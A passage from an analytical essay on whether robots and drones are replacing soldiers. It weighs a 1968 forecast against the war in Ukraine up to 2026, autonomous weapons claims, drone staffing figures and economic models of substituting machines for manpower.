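Drones were much easier to put into use than robot soldiers. Armies were flying reconnaissance drones before 1960. The US sent Predator drones to Bosnia in 1995, and the CIA put missiles on one in 2001.

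One reason is that robots on the ground are hard to control by radio. *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)*, a 1973 Science for the People article by activists who opposed the Vietnam War, explained that a remotely controlled machine without a cable needs a clear line of sight to its operator or to a relay. Aircraft can usually get this easily. The Predator receives a radio beam from a ground station and can switch to a satellite if it loses the beam, while a robot behind an apartment block may have neither link.

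The sky is also nearly empty, and an aircraft rarely has to distinguish a bush from a boulder. It can fly a simple programmed route while a person watches the pictures and identifies what they show, so drones could be useful decades before software could recognise objects. Even Congress set its target for ground vehicles five years later than its target for aircraft.

The activists thought that aircraft would soon replace the infantry patrol as well. They described a drone of about 30 pounds that would search the jungle at treetop height and call in guided shells on any guerrillas it found, and they expected the American military to deploy the whole system within "the next few years". Small drones in Ukraine have done much the same since 2022, about half a century later than the activists predicted. Both they and Westmoreland expected the technology to arrive much sooner than it did.

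Walking machines lagged further behind. In July 2014, 46 years after the forecast, the US Marines tried out one that carried food and water and followed a person (pictured with Thangam's review of Calder's collection).

### New forecasts, and Thangam's verdict on the old one

People kept making forecasts despite this. A 2009 article in the journal Contemporary Security Policy argued that robotic weapons could largely replace human soldiers in "one or two decades". The longer deadline is 2029, so the forecast has not yet failed. In the summary of his 2017 monograph for the U.S. Army War College, Bunker went further and wrote that "the robots are not only coming—they are here". The same summary states that armed robots had "no artificial intelligence (AI) whatsoever". Both statements can be true because he counts remotely controlled machines as robots, but readers who noticed only the first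 would have been misled.

Thangam sees the influence of science fiction in Thring's chapter but recommends it anyway, for its "sheer imagination". He thinks old forecasts are a useful reminder of how bad people are at predicting, largely because they start from the world as it is. He also suggests that a horrifying prediction can help prevent what it predicts. His best example is chemical weapons, where he thinks Calder's contributors underestimated the political will to hold back. Restraint is a plausible explanation for nerve gas, but it doesn't explain what happened to robot soldiers. The US government paid for them repeatedly, and they didn't work well enough.

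### Where the missing abilities stand in 2026

Thangam adds that image recognition "remains limited" even with machine learning and large datasets. His review was online by February 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so the remark may already be out of date for ordinary pictures of a man, a tree or a truck.

A weapon has to be right nearly every time. If a sentry gun at a busy checkpoint sees 5,000 people a week and misjudges 2 per cent of them, it makes 100 mistakes a week, and any of them could kill someone.

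Robots have also become better at moving around. Strange Horizons reports that by 2008 several robot cars had driven themselves around an abandoned town in a DARPA race while obeying traffic rules. But the race was on roads, and an infantryman also has to cross mud, rubble and ditches under fire.

The computing power that filled the Autonomous Land Vehicle would now fit in a pocket. This removes part of the old power problem, although the motors need as much energy as ever. Concrete still blocks radio signals, but better software can let a robot keep operating without one.

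The hardest missing ability is telling soldiers from other people, a problem that bothered General Clay in 1972. A camera may show clearly that a man is holding a rifle, but not whether he is a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats. Sharper pictures will settle some of these cases, but others depend on what the man was doing an hour ago or is about to do.

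## Are robots replacing soldiers in today's wars?

The best test of Thring's forecast so far is Ukraine, where both armies have used more and more robots since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. By the end of 2026, drones were causing most Russian casualties, by Ukraine's count, and robots on wheels or tracks were carrying most supplies to some parts of the Ukrainian front. But people steered nearly all of these robots, and infantry still had to occupy the ground.

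### Drones, casualties and supply runs

The typical weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft packed with explosive. Its pilot steers it into the target by watching the picture from its camera. By the second year of the war Ukraine could make "millions of units per year" of all types, David Kirichenko writes in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. The state procurement agency then ordered four times as many drones in 2026 as in the year before, according to h.ua's *Українські дрони задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026). This figure counts orders rather than deliveries, so the number of drones at the front may have grown much less.

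The Ukrainian General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in September 2026. Of these casualties, 32,739 were attributed to drones, or about 70 per cent according to Rushton (2026), *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. This share is probably the best figure available, because the Defence Ministry says it has a video of every hit, but both counts come from one side in the war. Units also have a reason to claim as many hits as they can, because verified hits earn them points to spend on equipment.

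In June 2026 РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) put drones' share of Russian losses higher, at more than 90 per cent. At that rate drones would have caused over 41,600 casualties in September, almost 9,000 more than the ministry counted. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said drones carry out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. This figure and the 70 per cent could both be true, since many drone strikes hit vehicles or equipment and wound nobody.

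Casualties have grown much more slowly than drone orders. H.ua's monthly counts rose by only 11 per cent between January and September. Some of the new drones may not have arrived, and Russian soldiers now move in very small groups, so each drone has fewer people to hit. These figures describe how soldiers die, and an army that loses 46,000 people in a month still has a great many at the front.

Uncrewed ground vehicles are closer to what Thring had in mind. Aerial drones have made a strip up to 20 kilometres deep, the "kill zone", too dangerous for ordinary trucks and ambulances, so Ukraine sends robots instead. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, against 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry data in Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The ministry's figure for November was 31,769, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's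 Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. That is only about 1 per cent more than in October, so the growth may be slowing, although one month is weak evidence. The November figure amounts to about a thousand missions a day, or roughly one for each kilometre of a front more than a thousand kilometres long.

These figures, too, come from a party to the war that gives units points for each mission. But the Ukrainian government is spending money on the machines. In April 2026, the Defence Ministry planned to order 25,000 of them in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine Moves to Replace Frontline Soldiers With 25,000 Ground Robots*.

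The vast majority of the missions are supply runs. The Third Army Corps, whose commander says it operates half of the Ukrainian army's ground robots, made about 20,000 runs in its first year. Censor.NET's *Biletskyi* reports that the robots moved nearly 4,000 tonnes of cargo, or about 200 kilograms a run, and brought back more than 600 wounded soldiers. Most soldiers who carry supplies forward come back alive, so the robots can't have saved a life on every mission, as President Volodymyr Zelensky implied when he said of the first 22,000 missions of 2026 that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times". But if one run in a hundred would have killed someone, the robots still saved 220 lives in three months.

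Russia uses ground robots too, though it is hard to say how many. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 of them in 2026, but its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports both numbers, which can't be counts of the same thing. Ukraine also says these losses force Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. If so, Russia still needs people in reserve for the job its robots were doing.

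### The machine gun at the crossroads

In 2025 a single armed robot did an infantry team's job at a crossroads for 45 days. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7, was a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun and 300 rounds. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) gives its price as $26,000 to $29,000. A spokesperson for the Third Army Corps called the action Ukraine's first "fully robotic defensive operation of a position".

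The operator sat about 10 kilometres away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Other soldiers flew drones over the area and sent back pictures. Once they had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired the gun. So the Droid was a remotely controlled weapon, and people did the searching, identifying and shooting.

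Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026) reports that a crew also had to service the robot every two days, about 4 kilometres from the line of contact. Each service took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries. The robot drove forward to the crossroads each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. "Held for 45 days" therefore seems to mean 45 daytime shifts, with somebody or something else presumably watching the crossroads at night.

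Nearly all of this account, including the claim that no Russian attack got through, comes from the unit and the manufacturer. It is still probably the closest documented case in the war of robots replacing soldiers in combat. No Ukrainian died, and an infantry team would otherwise have spent those weeks under fire.

It would be hard to repeat along the whole front. The Droid's 300 rounds last less than a minute in continuous fire, and the corps spokesperson said "there is never enough" battery charge or ammunition. Operators also need a lot of training. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that driving a ground robot is significantly harder than flying a drone, because there are many more obstacles, and that drone pilots can't simply switch.

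### A surrender to a robot

In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that its robots had taken a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region, along with two prisoners. The infantry had tried to storm the position before and failed. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* describes the attack, which went like this:

1. An FPV drone struck the position, and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up at the entrance to a dugout.
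2. The dugout was still partly standing, so the operators received an order to hit it again and drove a second robot towards it.
3. Two surviving Russians held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender.
4. A Ukrainian officer flew a small reconnaissance drone down to them. They followed it to the Ukrainian side and lay down on the ground.
5. Ukrainian infantry, who had been waiting to clear the area, occupied the treeline in 15 minutes.

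Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko report in *Robots don't bleed* that the operators were miles from the front line. The operators' commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told them that the position fell "without a single shot being fired", which is accurate only if exploding mines are not counted as shots.

The robots did what the infantry had failed to do, and nobody on the Ukrainian side was hurt. But the Russians could surrender only because an operator watching the camera read the cardboard sign and called off the second explosion. Without an operator, the software would have had to recognise the message.

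### Attacks without infantry

At least twice, Ukrainians have announced the first capture of a position by machines alone. The Third Assault Brigade claimed it in July 2025. In April 2026 Zelensky said that unmanned platforms had taken an enemy position by themselves "for the first time in the history of this war" and that the Russians there had surrendered, but he gave no exact location. The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) quotes Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, who thought it was probably "a small, secondary position" and said the next one might be larger.

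The Khartiia brigade had also taken a position with robots. A brigade spokesperson said it then sent people in to secure the position, and they found Russian bodies there, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*. These announcements conflict less if "taking" a position means driving out the defenders than if it means occupying it. Both Khartiia and the Third Assault Brigade needed people to occupy their positions.

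The largest reported attack of this kind took place near the town of Lyman in November 2026, and it failed. Russian Telegram channels said that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists them: two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight were meant to blow themselves up. 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026) reports the Russian claim that Russian reconnaissance spotted the group and that FPV drones and bomb-dropping drones repelled it.

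The Russians had an obvious reason to claim victory, but they also called the attack a worrying sign, which suggests they weren't simply boasting. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the attack failed but doesn't think the defeat is important, because Ukrainian factories are producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. If one does, the robots would have limited ammunition and batteries to defend a position the Russians would want back.

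Ukraine did better when it sent soldiers in after the robots. In September 2026 the Third Army Corps ran a counteroffensive, Operation Vivaldi, in the same area. Heavy drones flew attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, while other units jammed or shot down Russian reconnaissance drones and shelled command posts. Then Ukrainian troops advanced. The corps said it had regained more than 125 square kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*.

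Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*, reports that analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, noticed armoured vehicles reaching Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack and took this as a sign of Ukrainian superiority in drones. An army that wins the contest between drones can apparently use vehicles and infantry roughly as armies did before drones. The corps said of its own method, "Wars are won by infantry, but we protect our infantry."

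### How much the software decides

As The Decoder warns, "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". Most ground robots in Ukraine still need a constant link to an operator, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Where radio fails, the operator can use a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits the robot's range and can break. Onboard software mostly helps with particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator.

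Software is starting to drive ground robots. In December, Katola (2026) reported in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that the manufacturer Tencore claimed its software had driven robots on such a route. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* describes an autonomous mission of nearly 20 kilometres. If this was the same journey, the robots averaged little more than a kilometre an hour, though they may have stopped on the way. Tencore had called an earlier mission, in the summer, "maybe" the world's first.

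Self-driving software would solve many of the radio problems that probably limited SWORDS in Iraq. But a supply robot that finds its own way to a trench is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a drone on autopilot.

Flying drones are a harder case because software sometimes takes over in the last seconds before impact, which engineers call terminal guidance. For example, a pilot might use an FPV drone to find a supply truck, and the software might then guide the drone into it.

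1. The pilot flies the drone along a road by radio, sees a truck on the screen and decides to attack it.
2. A few hundred metres away, the pilot marks the truck on the screen, and the software stores what it looks like.
3. The drone dives. A jammer near the truck, or a hill between the drone and the pilot, cuts the link, and the screen goes blank.
4. The software looks for the truck in each new picture from the camera and steers to keep it in the centre until the drone hits it.

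A person chose this truck and approved this attack, so there was a human in the loop. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't call the drone back, just as a gunner can't call back a shell. Unlike a shell, though, the drone has software that may mistakenly start following an ambulance if one passes in front of the truck.

Now suppose the pilot marks a stretch of road on a map, tells the drone to attack military trucks there and launches it. The drone flies out of radio range, searches the road, classifies something as a military truck and dives at it. This drone is an autonomous weapon. Nobody has seen the truck, which may belong to a farmer.

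The two drones could have the same motor, camera and explosive. The first has to recognise an object it saw a moment ago, but the second has the much harder task of recognising a kind of object, from any angle and in any light, and telling it apart from everything that looks like it. Thring expected this second ability by 1978. Because the hardware is so similar, an army might be able to turn the first drone into the second with new software, and nobody watching from the ground would see the difference.

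Ukraine has experimented with swarms of autonomous drones, and in late 2026 an interceptor drone with AI on board shot down a Russian jet-powered attack drone. Armies have good reason to try autonomy first against uncrewed targets like this one, because a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

Ukrainian officials say that a human will stay in charge of ground robots that kill people. One told Washington Technology that everything in war "must be controlled and coordinated by a soldier". The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska said that because Ukrainian forces operate among civilians, including children and old people, letting robots decide to kill there would be "a very dangerous development". Outsiders can't easily check these statements of policy, which come from a country that depends on foreign support. But people did make the decisions in the actions at the crossroads and the dugout.

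The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that a year earlier, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones or autonomous weapons to hunt down General Khalifa Haftar's retreating soldiers. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target, and said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

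The panel described what the Kargu-2 drone could do, but didn't show that it was operating autonomously or that it had killed anyone. In the same passage, the panel wrote of soldiers being "remotely engaged", which suggests a human pilot. Many newspapers nevertheless concluded that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer later denied that the drone attacks people without an operator's command.

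The wreck of a Kargu-2 can prove that someone used it, but a crater doesn't show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. Investigators would need the software logs or a truthful account from the people who launched the drone. Autonomous attacks on people may therefore have happened in Libya or Ukraine without leaving good public evidence. Neither the newspapers' claim that they had happened nor a confident claim that they never have is well supported.

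### Is the infantry becoming obsolete?

The economist Noah Smith thinks they are. In a November 2025 essay that Asia Times republished, he recalled his 2013 prediction that autonomous drones might replace the gun-carrying infantryman, and called it "utterly vindicated". His argument is mostly about cost. Machines are getting cheaper and AI is improving, while soldiers become more expensive as countries get richer, because they could earn more elsewhere and because societies value each life more. He argues that drones will eventually be cheaper than infantry at any scale.

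Smith has so far been right that drones would dominate the battlefield, and he predicted it when many people thought jamming would stop them. But he also predicted that the drones would be autonomous, and that is still a forecast. He admits in the same essay that drones still depend on human pilots, who are scarce and have to stay fairly near the front.

Some Ukrainian commanders also expect to need less infantry. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, plans to replace about 30 per cent of its infantry with robots by the end of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. Other outlets report weaker versions. The Lowy Institute reports that he argues units with many ground robots "could" cut their front-line infantry by up to 30 per cent by then, and perhaps by 80 per cent in the future. The Milwaukee Independent gives the share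 as up to a third, "eventually".

Even the boldest of these would leave 20 per cent of the front-line infantry in place, which is far from making infantry "completely obsolete". Ukraine's new "drone assault units", which the Defence Ministry announced in April 2026, also combine infantry with aerial drones and ground robots.

Kirichenko argues that robots can't replace soldiers because people have to clear and hold terrain. When a few Russians slip through the line and hide in a town, Ukrainian soldiers have to go in and find them. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, says robots can already take some people off the front line, but the technology isn't good enough to replace them at scale. In RUSI's *Robots don't bleed*, the land warfare expert Robert Tollast compares ground robots used to hold territory alone to tanks without infantry support.

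The crossroads shows that this argument is partly right. A robot with a machine gun can hold a position in the sense that it can stop people from crossing open ground, but it can't search a cellar or take a rifle from a prisoner. Russian tactics exploit these limits. In November 2026 Russian soldiers near Lyman were still trying to infiltrate in groups of two to four, according to a Ukrainian brigade in Vivdych (2026), *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*.

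Both sides can use the observations of Michael Kofman, an American analyst whom Smith quotes at length. Kofman wrote in 2025 that "there is very little infantry forward" and that in many Ukrainian brigades the infantry now suffers fewer of the casualties. This could support the claim that infantry is becoming obsolete, but he also wrote that the casualties had shifted to drone operators and to the people who move supplies. The enemy hunts drone crews because they do so much of the killing. An infantryman who retrains as a drone pilot is still in the war, so fewer infantry casualties don't mean that robots are replacing soldiers in combat. Kofman adds that fog, wind and rain badly degrade drones, and that artillery still matters, especially in such weather.

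Two things could explain Ukraine's empty trenches. Drones may have made infantry so vulnerable that no sensible commander would put many people forward, or Ukraine may not have enough soldiers. RAND points out that Ukraine has spent four years fighting a more numerous enemy and struggles to recruit, so it needs robots to stay in the fight. If the shortage is the main explanation, it also helps the Russians, because small groups can slip through the gaps in the line.

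Russia, which has more people than Ukraine, now sends a handful of soldiers where it once sent tanks. It keeps sending them even though, by Ukraine's count, it loses tens of thousands every month. Its commanders would not accept those losses if they thought infantry was obsolete. Drones seem to have made fighting on foot much more dangerous, but neither army has found a way to take and hold a town without infantry.

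Smith could reply that this is only true for now, and he may be right. The missing abilities are practical, such as climbing stairs and operating without a radio link, and engineers are working on both. A good test would be whether a robot force can take a built-up area and hold it for several weeks, with people only steering and repairing the machines from behind the lines.

### Robots with legs

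Cellars and stairs are one reason armies are interested in robots with legs. RAND notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade through places that wheels and tracks can't cross. Most ground robots still use wheels or tracks because they are simple and cheap, and spare parts are easy to get.

So far the armed versions have mostly appeared in trials and displays. In 2024 the US Army sent a four-legged robot with a rifle to Saudi Arabia for testing, and Chinese soldiers brought similar machines to an exercise with Cambodia. Hitting targets on a range doesn't show that a robot can cope with jamming, mud or an enemy who shoots back, and SWORDS had also looked ready before the Army sent it to Iraq.

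Humanoid robots are at an even earlier stage. Ukraine has received two Phantom MK-1 humanoids, an American design, to test how useful they are in combat conditions, according to Pryamyi. The plan is to use them mainly for reconnaissance. That would take them near the front, which most legged robots have not reached, but small aerial drones already scout well. A humanoid will be closer to replacing an infantryman when it can do tasks such as following two armed men into a cellar.

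## Does military strength still depend on numbers of people?

A robot that replaces an infantryman at the front still needs people to support it. Whether a state's military strength depends on manpower is a question of how many people each robot needs and whether extra robots can make up for a shortage of people.

### The crew of an uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force has flown its Predator and Reaper drones in patrols that each keep at least one aircraft over a target area day and night. A patrol takes four aircraft and 108 people, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*. Of the 108 people, 49 work at mission control and 59 at an airfield nearer the war, where they launch, land and repair the aircraft. More than half of the 108 are mechanics.

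One pilot at a time flies the aircraft over the target, but mission control needs ten, because pilots also have to sleep, train and take leave. If ten pilots share the 168 hours in a week, each spends about 17 hours at the controls. The Air Force made ten crews per patrol its minimum in November 2015, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

These figures leave out the analysts who watch the video. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists jobs for 212 people, of whom 95 process what the drone collects and only 14 are pilots. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, an Air Force spokesman put the total for the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, at about 260, including some 160 image analysts.

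CSIS argues that analysts should be left out when comparing the staffing of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, because a crewed aircraft with the same cameras would produce just as much video to watch. That is right for judging whether taking the pilot out of the aircraft increases or reduces the number of people needed. But an air force that wants to do without manpower has to replace the analysts too, whichever kind of aircraft records the video.

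Commentators sometimes give similar totals for a single drone. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 RUSI guest commentary by Richard Drake, gives a figure of up to 150 to 200 people for each older drone. That looks like the total for a whole patrol, which uses four aircraft.

Drones did save labour per hour flown. A Reaper needs roughly as many people as some crewed aircraft, but at its peak each one flew almost 1,500 hours a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800. The Air Force could have used fewer people to get the same surveillance, but commanders asked for more surveillance instead. The Global Hawk should have taken over some of the work of the U-2, a crewed spy plane, but the U-2 fleet kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year while the Global Hawks built up to 32,000. CSIS concludes that the drones and their crews were added to the existing force. General Atomics,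 which makes the Reaper, helped pay for this research, but the conclusion does little to promote the aircraft.

The Air Force then struggled to find enough drone pilots and sensor operators, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). CSIS adds that a fifth of the pilot posts were empty in September 2019.

### Small drones and ground robots

A Reaper is a large and complicated aircraft, so a cheap drone that flies once and explodes ought to need fewer people. Rubicon, Russia's elite drone organisation, gives a good idea of how many. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia's Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* sets out the structure of a Rubicon detachment, as the analyst Rob Lee and the Ukrainian drone operator Dmytro Putiata reconstructed it. At full strength it has 474 people:

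- 247 in the strike units, which field 54 teams
- 64 in reconnaissance and in defence against enemy drones
- 39 at headquarters
- 124 in support, including mechanics, signallers, medics and people who handle explosives

Each strike team needs almost nine people, though usually only three or four of them fly its drones. But a full detachment could launch more than 400 drones a day, and perhaps 100 or more would hit something. Two Reaper patrols with their analysts need nearly as many people as the detachment but keep only two aircraft in the air. The comparison is rough, since a Reaper can watch an area for 16 hours and return, but the small drones allow far more attacks per person.

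This hasn't made the drone forces smaller. A Rubicon detachment had only 149 authorised posts in April 2025, less than a third of the present number. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says Russia's drone forces as a whole grew from 86,000 people in January 2026 to 114,000 on 1 May (Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*). He is counting an enemy's troops, so the figures may be off, but the growth is plausible. Commanders who get more out of each drone crew seem to want more crews, as American commanders wanted more Reaper patrols. They can't always get them, and Rubicon has filled only about 5,000 of its 9,000 posts.

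Brovdi's force combines 15 functions, such as jamming, surveillance and making explosives. When American generals ask him which drone is best, he says that for one pilot to make a kill, "a whole machine must work behind him" (DroneXL, 2026).

Ground robots need even more maintenance, because mud, mines and rough ground damage their tracks and motors. Ukrainian brigades put workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions so they can repair a robot in hours instead of sending it back to the factory, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Units also have to modify nearly every robot before they can use it, and soldiers estimate there are about 200 models in the country. Andrei Kushniarou, a battalion commander, told Euromaidan Press that without workshops, analysts and a supply of parts, a ground robot is "just a tool without a master" (*As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine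 must write the playbook*). The number of Ukrainian units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 in the first half of 2026, and many of the new units lacked experienced instructors.

Oleksandr Yabchanka, another Ukrainian robot commander, said in July 2025, "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk." In the same article, the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*, the analyst Jakub Janovsky expects Ukraine could eventually need fewer soldiers both at the front and in support. Both could be right, because a new machine needs the most people while an army is still learning to use it. The Ukrainian General Staff credits ground robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent. If the true figure is even half that, robots save manpower that crewing figures don't include, because an army doesn't have to replace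 a driver who wasn't killed.

Some military work has moved from the armed forces to civilian companies. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year, and by 2025 more than 500 were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The sociologist Morris Janowitz observed in 1960 that automated weapons blur the line between military and civilian work (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission*). Civilians in the arms industry can also become targets. Ferguson recalls that in 2024 American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German arms company that supplied Ukraine.

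A factory worker doesn't have to be young, fit or willing to risk being shot, so a country can find factory workers much more easily than infantry. The workers don't have to be its own citizens either. Ukrainian robot units rely on parts from China, which reduces the number of Ukrainians needed to make the robots but leaves the units without parts if a shipment doesn't arrive.

### When can machines make up for missing people?

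Economists use a simple formula to describe how far one input can stand in for another. Applied to an army, it could look like this:

M = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

M is military strength, K is the number of machines and L is the number of people. All three equal 1 for the starting army. The weight a, here 0.5, sets how much machines count relative to people. The key number, r, measures how easily machines can replace people. The results below are an illustration and don't measure any real army.

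| Machines (K) | People (L) | Strength if r = −1 | Strength if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

If r is −1, a hundred times as many machines almost double the army's strength, but even a million times as many can't more than double it, because the number of people limits it. If the army then loses half its people, it loses about half its strength. If r is 0.5, a hundred times as many machines make the army 30 times as strong, and it could keep most of that strength with no people at all. Only an army like this could be independent of manpower.

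Military strength still depends on numbers of people if the army has some necessary job that machines can't do. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army with 100 pilots can fly only 100 drones at once, even if it buys 1,000. The pilots' skill matters too. LSE IDEAS (2026) gives an estimate that up to 80 per cent of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot. That figure can only be rough, but it suggests that an army can't fix a shortage of good pilots by buying more drones.

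Drake's commentary for RUSI proposes a way round this bottleneck. An operator would give a group of drones a task, such as searching an area, and software would fly them while the operator authorised any attacks. If one person could supervise 20 drones, the same 100 pilots could fly 2,000. This would raise r considerably for piloting. But people would still have to charge, arm and repair 2,000 drones, so ground crew might become the bottleneck instead. CSIS suggests that software could predict when parts will fail and that robots could do some routine servicing, but neither would replace the mechanics soon. The army would also still need infantry to search cellars and guard prisoners.

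The value of r therefore varies by job, and is probably high for carrying supplies along a known track and low for occupying a town. The essential job that is hardest to give to robots limits how far an army can do without people.

The formula also leaves out the enemy, who can buy machines too. Suppose both sides have 100 times as many machines as before, but one has twice as many people. If r is −1, the larger army is almost twice as strong. If r is 0.5, it is only about 8 per cent stronger. So even when machines do most of the killing, numbers of people can decide a war between two well-equipped armies if people are still the bottleneck. Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion from history, arguing that when two sides have similar technology and are fighting for survival, each keeps escalating until only large numbers of people can decide the war.

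### Why rich countries' armies shrank anyway

Janowitz predicted the "decline of the mass army" in 1972. In the nineteenth century, military service had become part of being a citizen, and states raised huge armies of conscripts. Janowitz saw this arrangement breaking down from the 1960s, as technology and social change favoured smaller volunteer forces.

Over the following decades, he proved mostly right. Ferguson reports that since 2000 the British Army has shrunk from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950, and the Royal Air Force by 41 per cent. The US active-duty force fell from about 1.5 million people in 2008 to 1.28 million in 2024, while the base defence budget rose from roughly $480 billion to a requested $895 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

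However, an army can shrink and still depend on numbers of people. These countries spent most of the period fighting much weaker opponents, so they didn't find out what a small army can do against a large modern one. Some of the shrinking was also unintended, since the American forces missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000. Russia came closer to testing a small army in 2022, when it invaded Ukraine with about 150,000 troops. The Soviet Union had used about four times as many in 1968, the year of Thring's forecast, to put down Czechoslovakia, a much smaller country that barely fought back. The Russian force failed to take Kyiv, and Russia has been recruiting on a huge scale ever since. Poor planning had a lot to do with that failure, but the shortage of troops made it harder to recover.

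The political scientist Jonathan Caverley gives a different reason for buying machines in *Democratic Militarism* (2014). In a democracy with unequal incomes, the typical voter pays a fairly small share of the taxes but might have to fight. Using expensive weapons reduces that risk, and richer people pay most of the bill, so voters tend to prefer machines to soldiers. Caverley uses this to explain why the United States relied so heavily on firepower in Vietnam, where patrolling villages with many soldiers might have worked better.

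If Caverley is right, a country may replace soldiers with machines even when the machines are worse at the job. We can then infer from its purchases what voters will pay for, but not whether r is high. His theory fits the United States better than Ukraine, where an invasion left voters with much less choice about who would bear the burden.

Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues against measuring a country's power by its size. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, policed and protected, and what it consumes can't go into weapons. Nineteenth-century China had an enormous population and economy and still lost wars to Britain and Japan. Beckley proposes multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per person. A country with 100 million people who each produce $50,000 a year has the same $5 trillion GDP as one with a billion people who each produce $5,000,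 but by Beckley's measure the less populous country is ten times as powerful.

This is a good argument against relying on population alone, but his measure still includes population. If two countries are equally rich per person and one has twice as many people, the larger one counts as twice as powerful. His measure also covers resources in general, so we can't use it to decide whether a rich country should spend them on robots or on soldiers' pay.

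### Cheap prediction and human judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. Avi Goldfarb is an economist and Jon Lindsay studies international security. They set out the reasoning most plainly in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which divides a decision into four parts:

1. Data, such as a drone's video of a road.
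2. Prediction, which fills in missing information. The vehicle on the road is probably an army truck.
3. Judgment, which settles what matters. Destroying the truck may or may not be worth the risk to a family walking beside it.
4. Action, which here means attacking or holding back.

With AI, prediction takes much less work. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of the things they use with it, so a fall in the price of bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that easier prediction raises demand for judgment in the same way. For example, an army that can identify ten times as many trucks has ten times as many decisions to make about them.

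They allow an important exception when a commander can specify in advance exactly what to do in each situation, because machines can then apply that one act of judgment thousands of times. They expect this in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, but rarely in combat, where data are poor, goals are disputed, and a clever enemy will change the situation once he learns what the machines are good at.

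The exception may be larger than it looks. A commander who doesn't care about the family beside the truck has much less to judge, and "attack every vehicle on this road" is easy to specify. The argument is therefore strongest for armies that try to avoid harming civilians, which Arendt's man with the push button probably would not do.

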